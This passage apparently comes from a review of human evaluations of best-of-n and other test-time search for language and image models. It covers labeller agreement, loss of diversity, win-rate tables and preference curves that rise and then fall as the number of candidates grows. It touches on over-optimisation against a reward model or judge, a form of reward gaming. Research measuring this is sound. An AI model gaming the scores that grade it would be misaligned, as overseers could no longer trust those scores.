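Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected pictures by hand, or using a grader that differs from both the training reward and the search's judge. PreviewDiff's main scores come from the same Gemini model that guided its search, so its human ratings, which also put PreviewDiff first, are important evidence.

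### What near-perfect agreement means

In the third test, two labellers independently checked the same 123 pictures and agreed on 122. If their errors were independent, the formula used earlier for raters who agree 73% of the time gives each labeller an accuracy of about 99.6%. Inconsistent labels therefore explain very little of the difference between the models.

Agreement was this high because the question depended little on taste. People with very different preferences can still agree that a laptop is green and that it is to the left of a pizza. Detailed written rules about colours and counts also helped. Before the labellers had these rules, two of them agreed on only 361 of 407 pictures (89%) in a harder set. Many disputes were about colour, such as whether a cut watermelon counted as pink.

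The labels are therefore good evidence of whether pictures match their prompts, but not of which pictures people would rather have. An automatic aesthetic score gave both models' pictures about 5.4 out of 10, but no person graded their looks. The trained model's pictures were less varied. By one measure, 32 pictures for the same prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the base model. Someone who wants several ideas to choose from might prefer the base model.

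### How human verdicts change with more search

These studies used such different baselines that it makes little sense to rank their results by size.

| Study | Search that people graded | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Best-of-64 | One answer from the same model | 68% win rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Many drafts, comments and edits | One answer from the same model | 60% win rate |
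| Subramaniam and colleagues | Search with written criticism | Two other searches with similar budgets | Chosen most often, especially for content |
| Bhatnagar | Best-of-16 with the smaller judge | One picture from a trained model | 5.5 and 6.5 points fewer correct |

Both text studies favour search over a single answer, although the second only barely. The human tests of AlpacaFarm and UserAlign also favoured search.

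A win rate measured at one amount of search can't show whether a smaller search would have done as well or a larger one would have done worse. Wang and colleagues and Subramaniam and colleagues each had people grade each type of output at only one amount of search. Nakano and colleagues plotted human preference against the number of answers searched, up to 64. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted those preferences well, so Nakano and colleagues used it in place of people for their other measurements of search.

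Bhatnagar also tracked human verdicts across a range of values of n. The table gives the share of prompts for which people judged the chosen picture correct.

| Pictures (n) | A person chooses | The "perfect picker" chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| 16 | Not tested | 72.9% |
| 32 | Not tested | 74.4% |

Neither column really tests for over-optimisation. The person's results can't fall as n grows, because they count whether any of the first n pictures is correct. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the "perfect picker" stops at the first picture that passes, so extra candidates matter only when none has passed yet.

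When the judge was the smaller language model, which always picks the candidate with the highest score, the share of correct pictures was still rising at 32 candidates. The exception was a set of 140 prompts about objects that the training reward could not recognise, where the share peaked at 20 candidates and then fell by 0.6 points. These figures come from automatic graders, so they don't show what people would have seen.

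The human preference curves that extend beyond 64 candidates come from Stiennon and colleagues and from AlpacaFarm. Both rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Like WebGPT, these studies used language models that are now several generations old.

Such curves are expensive because they require many verdicts. With 44 usable requests, the test by Wang and colleagues would usually miss a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points, the gap between win rates of 50% and 65%. Even with 398 prompts, Bhatnagar's 95% intervals extend 4 to 5 points either way. The effect of going from 16 candidates to 64 could easily be smaller than that.
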